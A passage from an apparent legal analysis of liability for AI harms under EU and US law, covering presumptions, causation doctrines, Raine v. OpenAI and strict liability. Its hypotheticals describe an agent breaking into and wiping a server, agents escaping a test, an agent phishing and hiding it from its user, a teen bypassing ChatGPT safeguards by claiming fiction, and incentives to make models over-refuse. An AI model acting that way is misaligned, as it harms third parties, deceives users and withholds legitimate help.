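The developer may rebut every presumption in Article 10, but the directive does not specify how strong the rebuttal must be. If a presumption shifted only the burden of production, as presumptions do by default in American federal courts under Rule 301, one credible test report might be enough to rebut it. Developers could cite the recitals for this reading, since they describe the rule on excessive difficulties as helping claimants "while avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof".

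If the developer's test reports alone could end the presumption, the rule on excessive difficulties would be almost useless, because it applies after disclosure, when those reports are already in the case. It makes more sense to require the developer to persuade the court that the agent was not defective or did not cause the harm, but national courts will have to decide.

A developer can also accept that its product was defective and still escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This is often called the development risk defence. The European Union's recitals set the standard at the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a developer cannot rely on its own ignorance.

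A developer can discover a defect without being able to explain it, so this defence does not automatically cover AI systems that even their developers cannot explain. If a developer could have found the break-ins by running the agent ten thousand times, the defect was discoverable, even if no engineer could say why the agent behaved that way. The recitals also state that a developer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes.

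Knowledge that emerges after release can also defeat the defence, because knowledge counts until the product leaves the developer's control, and the developer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. An agent that runs on the developer's own machines may never leave its control. If, six months after release, researchers published a way to detect such attacks, and the agent attacked the family's server a year later, the defence would probably fail.

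Member states may abolish the defence, within limits. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it, Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. The developer of a defective agent could therefore be liable in Finland but not in Germany.

### Products and harms outside the directive

The 1985 product liability directive still governs products that reached the market before 9 December 2026, including an AI model released that November. But under the new directive's recitals, a substantial modification, whether through an update or the system's own continued learning, counts as a new release on the date it happens, so the model could later come under the new rules. Small updates don't have this effect. Because developers often replace and update models, much of the AI in use could be covered by the new directive within a year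 or two.

The directive covers cloud services as well as installed programs. It exempts free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity, though a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the result. It also excludes information as such, for example the contents of an e-book. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer, a court could reasonably find the defect in the software that generated it, although the developer might argue that the answer is information and not a product.

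The rules may not cover models that cause harm during testing. A developer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Putting a product into service means using it in the EU for the first time as part of a commercial activity. If Hugging Face's customers had suffered covered harm when OpenAI's agents escaped from their test, OpenAI could have raised this defence.

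The list of harms is narrower than the list of products:

- **Covered:** death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that are not used for work.
- **Not covered on their own:** pure economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination.

The rules for property and data differ slightly. If the agent ruined a laptop that a freelance designer used for both work and family photos, the designer could claim for the laptop but not for files used partly for work. A family that could restore its photos from a backup at no cost may have no loss to claim, since the directive compensates for material loss.

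The exclusion of economic loss matters particularly for agents, because people increasingly let them spend money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company is liable when an agent sold under its brand injures someone, but that the directive does not cover cases where the agent only loses the customer's money. It reports that JPMorgan leaves such losses with the customer. Mobley could not use the directive either, because his claim is for discrimination. For these harms, claimants must rely on other national law, usually without Article 10's presumptions.

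### A deadline that many countries will miss

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. By Reed Smith's count, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by late summer. Twelve others had draft laws, seven had taken only early steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no publicly known progress.

Germany had been behind, but its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December, with no government bill before parliament. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a new law on 19 November, but its proposed start date is 1 January 2027, more than three weeks after the deadline (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026).

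A directive binds governments, and a private person generally cannot enforce it directly against a company. If a country misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law, a family there would have to rely on the existing law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows. The family might also sue the state for failing to act in time, but that would be a long and indirect way to get compensation for a photo archive.

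### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The product liability directive does not help the company whose server the delivery agent wiped, at a cost of $400,000. In September 2022, the European Commission had proposed a companion measure for fault-based claims, the AI Liability Directive. It would have worked through national negligence laws, so it could have helped with any harm those laws compensate, including companies' losses and, in some countries, discrimination.

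The proposal would have let a court order the developer or deployer of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence, even before the claimant sued. The claimant would have needed a plausible claim and must have made proportionate attempts to get the evidence from the defendant. If a defendant disobeyed such an order in a damages suit, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care.

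The other part was a rebuttable presumption of causation. The claimant had to show that the defendant had breached a duty intended to prevent this kind of harm, that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI system's output, and that the output caused the harm. The court would then presume that the breach had caused the output. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption applied only if the court thought causation excessively difficult to prove.

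If the delivery agent was not high-risk, the server's owner would have had no special right to its logs or test results, and would still have had to prove breach. But if the owner had proved, for example, that the developer broke a legal duty to test for break-ins, the owner would not have had to show how the missing test led to this attack, which even the developer's own engineers might be unable to explain.

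The Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its 2025 work programme because it foresaw no agreement. Stanciuc sees the decision as part of the Commission's wider effort to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. The debate reopened in October 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist in the European Parliament, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", and Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked for a liability law that also covers testing and development. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links the renewed calls to recent incidents involving AI agents.

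Arba Kokalari, the Swedish centre-right member who led the Parliament's work on the AI omnibus, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. That is a better answer to calls for more safety duties than to calls for liability, because the Act lets regulators fine a company that breaks its rules but does not entitle the owner of a wrecked server to damages. While parts of the Act are delayed, claimants also have fewer duties whose breach they could prove.

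### Hiller and Sewell's presumption of malfunction

In the United States, Hiller and Sewell argued in a 2025 law review article that courts should adopt a "rebuttable presumption of AI malfunction" without waiting for a statute. When someone uses an advanced, opaque AI system to make consequential decisions about individuals, a court would presume that the system is biased or flawed. To rebut the presumption, the developer or vendor would have to explain how the system makes its decisions.

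Some supporters of the presumption justify it partly by which party can explain the system and partly by common sense about how opaque systems behave. They also object to "self-designed opacity", arguing that a company that chose to build or buy an opaque system should not benefit from that choice.

Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine starts from something the system visibly did wrong, whereas Hiller and Sewell's presumption depends on the kind of system and how people use it, so a claimant can invoke it without a known failure. The presumption would not help the server's owner, because breaking into a server is not a decision about an individual in their sense. It fits hiring, lending and insurance much better.

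They extend the presumption to discrimination by deriving from it a second presumption, of disparate impact. In *Mobley*, the claimant would have pointed to an opaque AI tool that screened out his applications, and the court would have presumed that the tool disadvantaged his group until Workday explained otherwise. Workday would have had a strong reason to ask its customers for the applicant data that Mobley's lawyers failed to get.

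The 1991 Act limits how far a court could take such a presumption under Title VII. It requires the claimant to persuade the court that a disparity exists, and only a new statute could shift that burden. A judicial presumption could at most shift the burden of production, which a developer might meet with its own bias statistics. The claimant would then have those statistics to challenge, which Mobley did not.

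A deeper problem is that opacity is weak evidence of bias. An inscrutable tool may treat every group alike, and even a simple, fully published scoring rule can be badly biased if, like SafeRent's, it fails to count housing vouchers. In *Danfoss*, the union showed an average pay gap as well as the employer's secrecy. Hiller and Sewell would not require the claimant to show any gap. Courts might do better to require some sign of unequal treatment, even a small survey like Huskey's, before presuming the rest of the claimant's case.

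### When nobody can rebut the presumption

Developers can object that a presumption nobody can rebut amounts to strict liability. If courts presume fault and accept only an explanation that no engineer can give to rebut it, careful developers will lose along with careless ones.

The objection is weak when the developer has the evidence. The employer in *Danfoss* could publish its criteria, and a developer that triggers the presumption by withholding evidence could have avoided it by disclosing that evidence. Developers can also answer a presumption of breach with their test results and release records.

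A developer can often rebut a presumption of bias or causation by rerunning the system, just as a claimant's expert might. If a hiring tool's pass rates barely change when the developer alters only the details that reveal age, those details probably do not cause the rejections, even if nobody can explain any individual decision. Suppose the family alleges that the delivery agent lacked a particular safeguard, and the developer finds 40 break-ins in 10,000 runs without the safeguard and 36 in 10,000 with it. The missing safeguard then accounts for about a tenth of the break-ins, so its absence probably did not cause the archive's destruction.

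This suggests a change to Hiller and Sewell's proposal. If "explain" means tracing how the model reached one decision, the presumption would be nearly impossible to rebut for the most advanced systems, but developers would have a fair chance of rebutting it if courts accept evidence of how the system behaves across many cases. That evidence would have to concern the harm in question, since a high overall accuracy score can hide poor treatment of one group.

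Under the product liability directive's rule on excessive difficulties, claimants must still show that a defect and its causal role are likely. A family whose server crashed the day after they hired the agent would not get a presumption from the timing alone. This answers the complaint a developer would make that the directive, which already requires no fault, also removes the need for a defect. That need separates product liability from insuring customers against every accident.

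The objection is right about the remaining cases. Some failures are too rare to reproduce, or depend on conditions that no one recorded, so no experiment can show whether a defect was responsible. Once the claimant has made a defect seem the likely cause, the developer pays, even if it was careful and no defect caused the harm. The EU accepted that outcome for personal injuries and damage to private property. A legislature that wants the same result for a wider range of harms could enact strict liability directly, which would spare both sides the cost of arguing over a rebuttal that cannot succeed.

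## Proving that the developer's fault caused the harm

Where no European presumption of causation applies, a claimant who has proved that a developer was careless must still prove that the carelessness caused the harm. For the server's owner, that means answering three questions:

- Did the delivery agent destroy the data?
- Would the owner have lost the data anyway, for example to another intruder who guessed the same weak password?
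- Would the data have survived if the developer had taken the care it neglected?

The last question, which is easy to overlook, is whether the careless part of the defendant's conduct made the difference. Suppose a driver with an expired licence hits a pedestrian who runs out from behind a bus. The driver broke the law and the car caused the injury, but renewing the licence would not have prevented it. Ramakrishnan uses the scholarly term "tortious-aspect causation" for this required link between carelessness and harm.

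Nobody disputes that the delivery agent destroyed the data. In other cases, the claimant may struggle even to show which system acted. Corporate Compliance Insights notes that this is because developers update and retrain their models. Fernández Llorca and colleagues list four features of AI that make causation hard to prove, including learning after release. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that negligence and wrongful-death claims over chatbots will depend on causation.

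### What a skipped test would have changed

Suppose the owner proves that the developer carelessly skipped a standard test for break-ins. The owner must still show that the test would have revealed the problem, that the developer would then have added a safeguard or held the agent back from release, and that this would have prevented the attack.

An expert with the same version of the agent can estimate part of this. If the agent breaks in during 40 of 10,000 runs, a standard test of 400 runs would have caught at least one break-in about 80 percent of the time:

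1 − 0.996^400 ≈ 0.80

If 10,000 runs produce 40 break-ins, a test of 100 runs would have had only a 33 percent chance of catching one, so the size of the skipped test matters a great deal. The expert can also add the missing safeguard and repeat the 10,000 runs. If the number of break-ins falls from 40 to 10, the safeguard would probably have stopped about 75 percent of them.

No experiment can show how the developer's managers would have reacted to a bad result. The owner has to rely on their messages, their testimony and what they did about earlier failures. If that evidence suggests an 80 percent chance that they would have added the safeguard, the chance that the skipped test made the difference is

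0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.48

or 48 percent. The owner loses, although each step is more likely than not. Jurors rarely multiply probabilities like this, but a defence lawyer can attack each step separately.

Under English law, defendants cannot escape liability by saying they would have been careless at the next step too. The House of Lords accepted this in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a case about a doctor who failed to attend a sick child. The same principle would prevent a developer with a habit of ignoring bad results from arguing that a skipped test made no difference because the developer would have released the agent anyway.

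What the owner must prove also depends on what the owner calls careless. If the breach is the missing safeguard instead of the missing test, the 75 percent figure is enough to prove causation. But breach becomes harder to prove, because the owner must show that a careful developer would have known to add that safeguard. If the breach is releasing the agent at all, causation is even easier to prove, since an agent kept in the laboratory would not have attacked a customer's neighbour. But few juries would find the release itself careless without strong evidence of danger.

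### When courts have relaxed the proof

Missing warnings raise the same difficulty as missing tests. A claimant who says a manufacturer should have warned of a danger must show that someone would have read and obeyed the warning. The injured person may be dead, and a survivor has a motive to say they would have been careful. Many American courts therefore apply a "heeding presumption", under which they assume that the user would have followed an adequate warning unless the manufacturer shows otherwise. According to Ramakrishnan, this lets claimants reach the jury with fairly weak evidence of causation.

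The presumption would suit a claim that the developer never warned the delivery firm that the agent uses any password it finds. It does not cover a skipped test, because the uncertainty there is about how the developer itself would have reacted. But a court could presume, by analogy, that a developer would have acted on a bad result. The owner's chance would then rise to 0.8 × 0.75, or 60 percent, which is enough to win.

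*Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998) sets out a broader rule. Doctors at a naval hospital told Patricia Zuchowicz to take twice the maximum recommended dose of the drug Danocrine, and she developed a rare and fatal lung disease. The government admitted negligence, but the drug might have harmed her even at the proper dose, and nobody had formally studied doses as high as hers. Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a particular kind of accident, and "a mishap of that very sort did happen", a court may find that the negligence caused it. The negligent party must then produce evidence to the contrary.

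This "causal-link rule" fits the server case well if the developer skipped a test for break-ins and the agent then broke in. It fits badly if the owner proves only that the developer was disorganised or released the agent in a hurry, because such carelessness does not point to any particular accident. The judge in *Zuchowicz* also did not rely on the rule alone, because two experts testified that the drug had caused the disease. Many AI cases will lack such testimony.

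Courts have gone further when the defendant's carelessness left the plaintiff without evidence. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a California motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the sign the law required in place of one. No one saw them die. The state's supreme court made the motel prove that its failure had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. A developer that breaks a legal duty to keep logs is in much the same position, though one with no such duty could argue that the case doesn't apply to it.

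Sometimes the claimant cannot tell which of several careless parties caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards Charles Summers at the same moment, and a pellet hit his eye. He could not show whose shot it was, so the Supreme Court of California required each hunter to prove that he was not responsible, a rule known as alternative liability. The delivery firm's case would resemble *Summers* if the firm had used agents from two developers, both developers had skipped the test for break-ins, and the records showed only that one of the two agents attacked. If only one developer had been careless, the rule would not apply, since it could make a careful company pay for a rival's fault.

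*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) involved too many possible culprits for that approach. Judith Sindell developed tumours after her mother took DES, a drug for preventing miscarriage, while pregnant with her. About 200 companies had sold DES, and decades later Sindell could not identify which one had made her mother's pills. The same court allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay in proportion to its share of the market unless it proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took. The companies had sold an interchangeable product with the same danger, so over many cases each would pay for roughly the harm it had done.

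| Device | Condition that justified it | AI case that meets it | AI case that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heeding presumption | Nobody can know how the user would have reacted to a missing warning | Developer hid a known danger from users | Developer skipped a test |
| Causal-link rule | The carelessness raised the risk of the accident that happened | No test for break-ins, then a break-in | General haste, then a break-in |
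| Alternative liability | Every possible culprit was careless and is in court | Agents from two careless developers, one of which attacked | Some possible culprits were careful or are unknown |
| Market-share liability | Many makers sold interchangeable products | Several firms hosted identical copies of one model | The models differ in safety |

### Weil and Ramakrishnan on causation

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro, thinks many claims against AI developers will fail because claimants must link their injury to a particular failing. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) imagines a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides to steal identities through phishing emails and hides this from the user. The victims would have to prove that the developer neglected a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft, "which may not be possible".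 In an earlier summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil adds that under current law a claimant cannot simply argue that the developer could have chosen not to build or release the system. Weil therefore favours strict liability, which the next section covers.

Ramakrishnan answers that courts have faced this kind of problem before and have repeatedly relaxed rules that would otherwise shut out a whole class of deserving claimants. The biggest example is asbestos, where people with cancer could seldom prove which company's fibres had caused it. According to an official comment in the Third Restatement, many courts are lenient about causation when the defendant's wrongdoing is clear, especially if the claimant has gathered all the evidence they reasonably could.

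In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a sailor went overboard at some point in the five or more hours before his shipmates noticed he was missing, and the captain chose not to search. A federal appeals court held the shipowner fully liable, even though the sailor may well have drowned long before a search could have reached him.

Jury procedure helps claimants as well. Jurors usually return a single general verdict, without separate answers on breach and causation, so strong evidence of carelessness can make up for weak evidence that it caused the harm. Ramakrishnan also argues that releasing a dangerous model can itself be the careless act. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

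Ramakrishnan describes what courts do more accurately, and the precedents suggest that Weil overstates the difficulty of proving causation when breach is clear. The government admitted its negligence in *Zuchowicz*, the motel in *Haft* had broken a safety law, and everyone knew that the captain in *Gardner* had not searched. Many claimants against AI developers will not have such a clear breach.

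Causation is harder to prove if the claimant relies on Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine to prove breach. The jury would infer carelessness from the harmful behaviour and then causation from the carelessness, so the behaviour alone would establish both. The claimant also doesn't have to name the precaution that the developer neglected, but unless a precaution is named, the jury cannot ask whether it would have prevented the harm. The claimant could reply that a careful company would have found the danger and then fixed or withheld the model. Like the inference of breach, that reply is more convincing for a known danger, such as a chatbot encouraging suicide, than for a new kind of failure.

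Weil's phishing example falls between these cases. Phishing is a familiar crime, and an expert could test whether common safeguards stop the agent from attempting it. If they do, the victims can point to a precaution the developer could have taken. If no available safeguard would have stopped it, the victims must argue that the developer should not have released the agent, and the outcome depends on which of the two scholars is right about release.

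### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT advised their 16-year-old son, Adam, on how to kill himself (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). Their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* claims negligence and strict product liability, and on both grounds it alleges a defective design and a failure to warn.

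OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is to blame and says the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to ThePrint's *In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen’s death*. Ramakrishnan notes that OpenAI's answer to the lawsuit also alleges that Adam had a mental illness before he started using ChatGPT. OpenAI also argues that he broke its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", Gizmodo reports.

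The allegation of earlier illness suggests that Adam might have died anyway. It is not a complete defence, because under California's standard jury instructions the defendant's conduct must be a "substantial factor" in the harm but need not be the only one. But conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. American courts have also traditionally treated suicide as the victim's own act, which breaks the chain of causation. There are exceptions, such as when the defendant's conduct produced an impulse the person could not control.

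The fact that Adam died after using ChatGPT does little by itself to prove that ChatGPT caused his death. Lawyers who brought a group of related suits said ChatGPT had 67.7 million weekly users in the US in August 2025. At the general US suicide rate of about 14 per 100,000 a year, roughly 9,500 people in a group that size would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. The Raines' case therefore depends on what ChatGPT said to Adam and how he responded.

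Both sides have the logs of those conversations. *Acting with AI* (2026) would make such logs the main evidence for dividing fault between people and AI systems. They are better evidence than most families have after a suicide, but each side can quote them selectively. Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable* points out that the complaint hardly mentions ChatGPT's attempts to steer Adam towards help. The logs also cannot show what he would have done if the chatbot had ended the conversation or alerted someone.

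According to the same commentary, the complaint shows that Adam often got around ChatGPT's safeguards by saying he was writing fiction. A developer might argue that bypassing its safeguards, known as jailbreaking, breaks the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that the developer would have to prove who the user was, that the user jailbroke the model, and possibly that its safeguards against jailbreaking were good enough. In *Raine*, the dispute would be about whether the safeguards were good enough. If claiming to write fiction is an obvious way around them, a careful developer would have tested for it, and Adam's use of it would be the risk that such a test is meant to catch.

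OpenAI's statement that the model passed its safety tests could help either side. If thorough tests missed the problem, perhaps the extra weeks of testing that the family says OpenAI cut would have missed it too. But the family could argue that the tests were too short or too simple to reproduce months of intimate conversation. The best way to find out would be to rerun the tests on the same version of the model with longer conversations.

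The causal-link rule would help the Raines if they proved that OpenAI neglected to test for encouragement of suicide, since that is the harm they allege. They would still have to prove that breach, which OpenAI contests. *Haft* is a California precedent for shifting the burden of persuasion, but the hotel there had left no witness, whereas *Raine* has a written record of the conversations. *Summers* and *Sindell* are not relevant because nobody disputes which chatbot Adam used.

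The heeding presumption is less promising for the Raines' claims about warnings. In *Motus v. Pfizer* (2001), a suicide case about the antidepressant Zoloft, a federal judge declined to apply it under California law. OpenAI could also try to rebut it by showing that Adam ignored more than 100 suggestions to get help. But advice to call a helpline is different from a warning that the chatbot itself may be dangerous, and the Raines could say they would have stopped Adam from using it if they had received such a warning.

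In the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California agreed on 3 February to coordinate *Raine* with 11 other suits. OpenAI supported the move and Matthew Raine opposed it. Murphy paused all 12 suits until a new trial judge took charge, and barred discovery motions in the meantime. Tech Justice Law's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP* reports that California's Judicial Council then centralised the cases in San Francisco. The order did not decide whether ChatGPT caused any of the injuries. In October, Tech Justice Law filed three more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco.

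Coordinating the cases could let the families share the cost of finding out what better tests would have revealed and how OpenAI would have reacted. The lawyers who requested coordination told the Superior Court of California that the original eight cases all alleged a lack of reasonable safety testing, and that discovery would involve terabytes of data. Each family would still have to prove what would have happened to its own relative.

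### An attack with an unidentified open-weight model

Weil generally expects claimants to know whom to sue. In the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), he says that a specific AI system is likely to injure specific people, unlike climate change, where everyone's emissions contribute to the harm. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), he concedes that it will not always be possible to trace harm to whoever is responsible.

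Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the most likely exception. Suppose an unknown intruder runs one on a private computer, uses it to break into the server and disappears. The owner finds fragments of attack code that an AI probably wrote. No developer has a log, because the model ran entirely on the intruder's computer. Ramakrishnan observes that the victim will find it harder to prove which model the attacker used than if the attacker had accessed it through a developer's own service.

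If the police find the intruder's computer, the model may still be on it. Otherwise, an expert could run the likely models and compare the code they write with the fragments, but the intruder may have modified the model, and different models can write similar code. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, so the owner needs no court order to learn how readily each one helps with an attack.

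*Summers* would not fill the gap. There may be dozens of candidate models, some from careful developers or from companies beyond the court's reach, and the intruder may have used none of them. *Sindell* deals with large numbers, but its logic depends on interchangeable products. Suppose there are only two candidates. Model A has 60 percent of downloads and helps with 1 in 100 attack requests, while Model B has 40 percent and helps with 30 in 100. Dividing the $400,000 loss by downloads would charge A's developer $240,000. Weighting downloads by how often each model helps would charge it only about

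$400,000 × (0.6 × 0.01) / (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.30) ≈ $19,000

and leave B's developer to pay about $381,000. The weighted division is fairer, but it requires reliable figures for downloads and for how criminals use each model. Copies pass from person to person without any count. Most courts have also confined market-share liability to DES, although Wisconsin extended a version of it to lead paint in *Thomas v. Mallett* (2005), where the products were not identical.

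Even if the victim can identify the model, its developer could dispute causation by arguing that the intruder would otherwise have downloaded a rival's model and done the same damage. That argument is strong if several equally capable models were available, and weak if this one was far better at hacking or had far fewer safeguards. A court might hesitate to accept it even when it is true, because the developer of every comparable model could say the same, and the victim could then recover damages from none of them.

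The developer could also blame the intruder's crime. That defence might not succeed. Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version of its Llama model to build a bioweapon. But he thinks Meta would not be liable if the release merely helped rival laboratories catch up, and that pressure led OpenAI to release something dangerous in a hurry.

These obstacles give developers a reason to release models in whatever way leaves the least evidence. Ramakrishnan sees negligence law as a partial remedy, because a jury can treat a risky open release as careless if the developer had no good reason for it. The risk of liability deters a developer only if the developer expects someone to connect the release to an attack. A court could extend *Haft* by treating the open release as the reason no log exists and making the developer disprove causation. But the motel in *Haft*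 had broken a law that, if obeyed, would have put a witness by the pool, while a developer that publishes its weights usually has no legal duty to record who runs them.

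## Strict liability: recovery without proof of fault

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its system causes even if it proves that it took reasonable care. This goes further than shifting the burden of proof, which keeps breach as an issue but makes the developer disprove it. Suppose the developer of the delivery agent convinces the jury that it tested the agent thoroughly and installed every sensible safeguard. The developer would win if the law had only shifted the burden of persuasion, but under strict liability it still owes the server's owner $400,000.

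Under strict liability, the owner must still prove the loss and show that the agent caused it, but no longer has to prove that more care would have saved the data, which the owner who relied on a skipped test could not prove. Nobody has to work out what better tests would have revealed or how the managers would have reacted. Strict liability helps much less when someone's server was attacked with an unidentified open-weight model, because the victim still cannot say which developer to sue.

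Lawyers often call product liability strict too, but claimants must still prove a defect or, in the EU, obtain a presumption of one. American law on design defects is closer to negligence than the word "strict" suggests. As Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out, the Third Restatement's 1998 volume on products calls for weighing a design's risks against its usefulness.

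### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts already apply strict liability to a few activities without requiring a defect. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of someone hit by rubble from blasting and someone whose hand is bitten off by a neighbour's pet tiger. Both can recover even if the defendant took reasonable precautions.

Section 20 of the Third Restatement sets two conditions for calling an activity abnormally dangerous. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. The Second Restatement treats common usage as one of six factors, which also include the activity's value to the community. Strict liability covers only harm that results from the danger that makes the activity abnormal. If a truck carrying dynamite runs over a pedestrian without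 exploding, the pedestrian has an ordinary negligence claim.

Weil argues that training and deploying frontier models is clearly not in common usage, because so few companies can afford the computing power. The harder question is whether a highly significant risk remains after reasonable care. *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson, 2024) relies on developers' admissions that they do not know what their systems can do. Those admissions are some evidence of risk, but not of its size.

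Accidents are better evidence, but only if the developer was careful. A claimant who relies on section 20 wants to show that agents escape even when developers are careful, whereas one who relies on res ipsa loquitur wants to show that this seldom happens. The four nonprofits allege that developers know of no reliable way to control their systems. That allegation would therefore support strict liability, though it would weaken a negligence claim.

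Ramakrishnan doubts that courts will extend the rule to AI. Courts have generally refused to apply it to companies that sell dangerous things, such as guns, rather than to people who use them. He also expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many developers, which would make it harder to call the activity uncommon and so weaken the claimant's case under section 20.

The developer of the delivery agent may run the agent on its own machines, which makes the developer look less like a gun seller. But the Third Restatement defines physical harm as harm to people, land or tangible property, so the server's owner would still have to argue that wiping a disk damages the disk.

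### Risks that no known precaution removes

Weil's main argument for strict liability is that negligence law cannot cover some failures. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil considers harm from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". In such a case, there is no neglected precaution for a claimant to identify.

Economists make a similar point about driving. A truck driver who takes a longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier puts more pedestrians at risk, but hardly any judge would let a jury call that choice careless. Negligence law therefore gives the driver a reason to drive carefully but not to drive less. Strict liability gives the driver a reason to do both, because the driver pays for every accident. For an AI developer, driving less would mean delaying or cancelling a release.

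Ramakrishnan again answers that the release itself can be careless. He cites *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a ball from a cricket ground. Lord Reid said that if people could not play cricket there without creating a substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all". Ramakrishnan adds that society accepts the ordinary risks of driving but does not similarly tolerate the release of a dangerous AI system. He thinks a developer that told a jury it could do nothing about the danger would invite punitive damages. AI developers facing such claims all say they took reasonable precautions, and he has found none that called its model's behaviour impossible to predict or prevent.

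Releasing a model can be negligent, but a release that causes harm isn't always so. In *Bolton v Stone*, a woman hit by a cricket ball lost her claim because the House of Lords thought the risk too small to make the cricket club careless. A model could likewise be worth releasing on balance and still destroy a stranger's data. The developer would not have breached its duty of care, so the stranger would bear the loss unless liability were strict.

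Under negligence, the server's owner has to persuade a jury that the release was unreasonable, probably using the developer's own records of what it knew. Strict liability leaves the developer to judge whether the release is reasonable, and the developer pays if someone gets hurt.

### Benefits the developer does not capture

Ramakrishnan's first objection is that strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm it causes, although it earns only part of the benefit it creates. Suppose a model would bring society $500 million in benefits and cause $50 million in harm that no precaution could prevent. If the developer expects to earn only $40 million, strict liability makes the release unprofitable, and society forgoes a net gain of $450 million. If it expects to earn $60 million, it releases the model with or without strict liability, and the rule only affects who bears the $50 million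 loss.

One traditional reply is that an activity should stop if it cannot pay for the damage it causes, as an English judge said of dangerous machines in *Powell v. Fall* (1880). Ramakrishnan responds that liability has probably driven useful vaccines off the market. He thinks the problem is worse for foundation models, because a general-purpose technology tends to benefit many people who never pay its maker.

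Strict liability could also change which questions a model answers. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer deciding how freely its model should discuss safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever a user misuses the answer, it will train the model to refuse too often. In another example, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from a crypto wallet. He doubts that any court would hold the developer liable merely because its model taught well.

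Weil would keep strict liability and use grants, tax credits or prizes to reward the kinds of AI development that benefit others. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change a developer's incentives to give or refuse a particular answer. A developer with a large grant still saves money by making its model refuse the question about doses. To change those incentives, a subsidy would have to reward particular answers in particular circumstances, which no legislature is likely to attempt.

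The objection is much weaker when the system plainly malfunctions, because nobody benefits from a failure such as an agent wiping a stranger's server while booking deliveries. Ramakrishnan accepts that a carefully written strict liability rule for such malfunctions would largely avoid the objection, though he prefers to let juries infer negligence.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is model legislation, published in July, that would impose strict liability by statute. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Its bill treats frontier AI development as an ultra-hazardous activity, but only when a model causes catastrophic harm. Any of these would qualify, in a single event or over any 12-month period:

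- the deaths of at least 100 people
- serious injury to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- at least $1 billion in property damage

The bill covers only general-purpose models that are powerful enough to cause such harm and that took more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic calculations) to train. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each running at 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need almost four months to perform that many operations.

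Only the companies that train or control these models would be liable. The bill exempts deployers, distributors, end users and universities, among others, so the delivery firm would not have to pay. The bill also voids contract clauses that would let the developer pass the cost on to the firm. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, a victim could recover the whole loss from any of them, and they would then divide it according to what each contributed to the harm. No developer could defend itself by saying that the model acted on its own.

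A developer that releases a model's weights would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by modified versions. Victims would still have to show which model caused the harm. They would also have to argue about what the developer could have foreseen, as they would in a negligence case.

The institute argues that "victims can't prove what they can't see", because only a few companies can see the design, training and safety choices. That is true of the server's owner, but the bill would help the owner only if the agent's break-ins caused at least $1 billion in property damage within 12 months. That would take 2,500 losses of $400,000, and the owner might need the developer's records to find the other victims. The owner would also need those records if the developer disputed how much computing power it had used in training.

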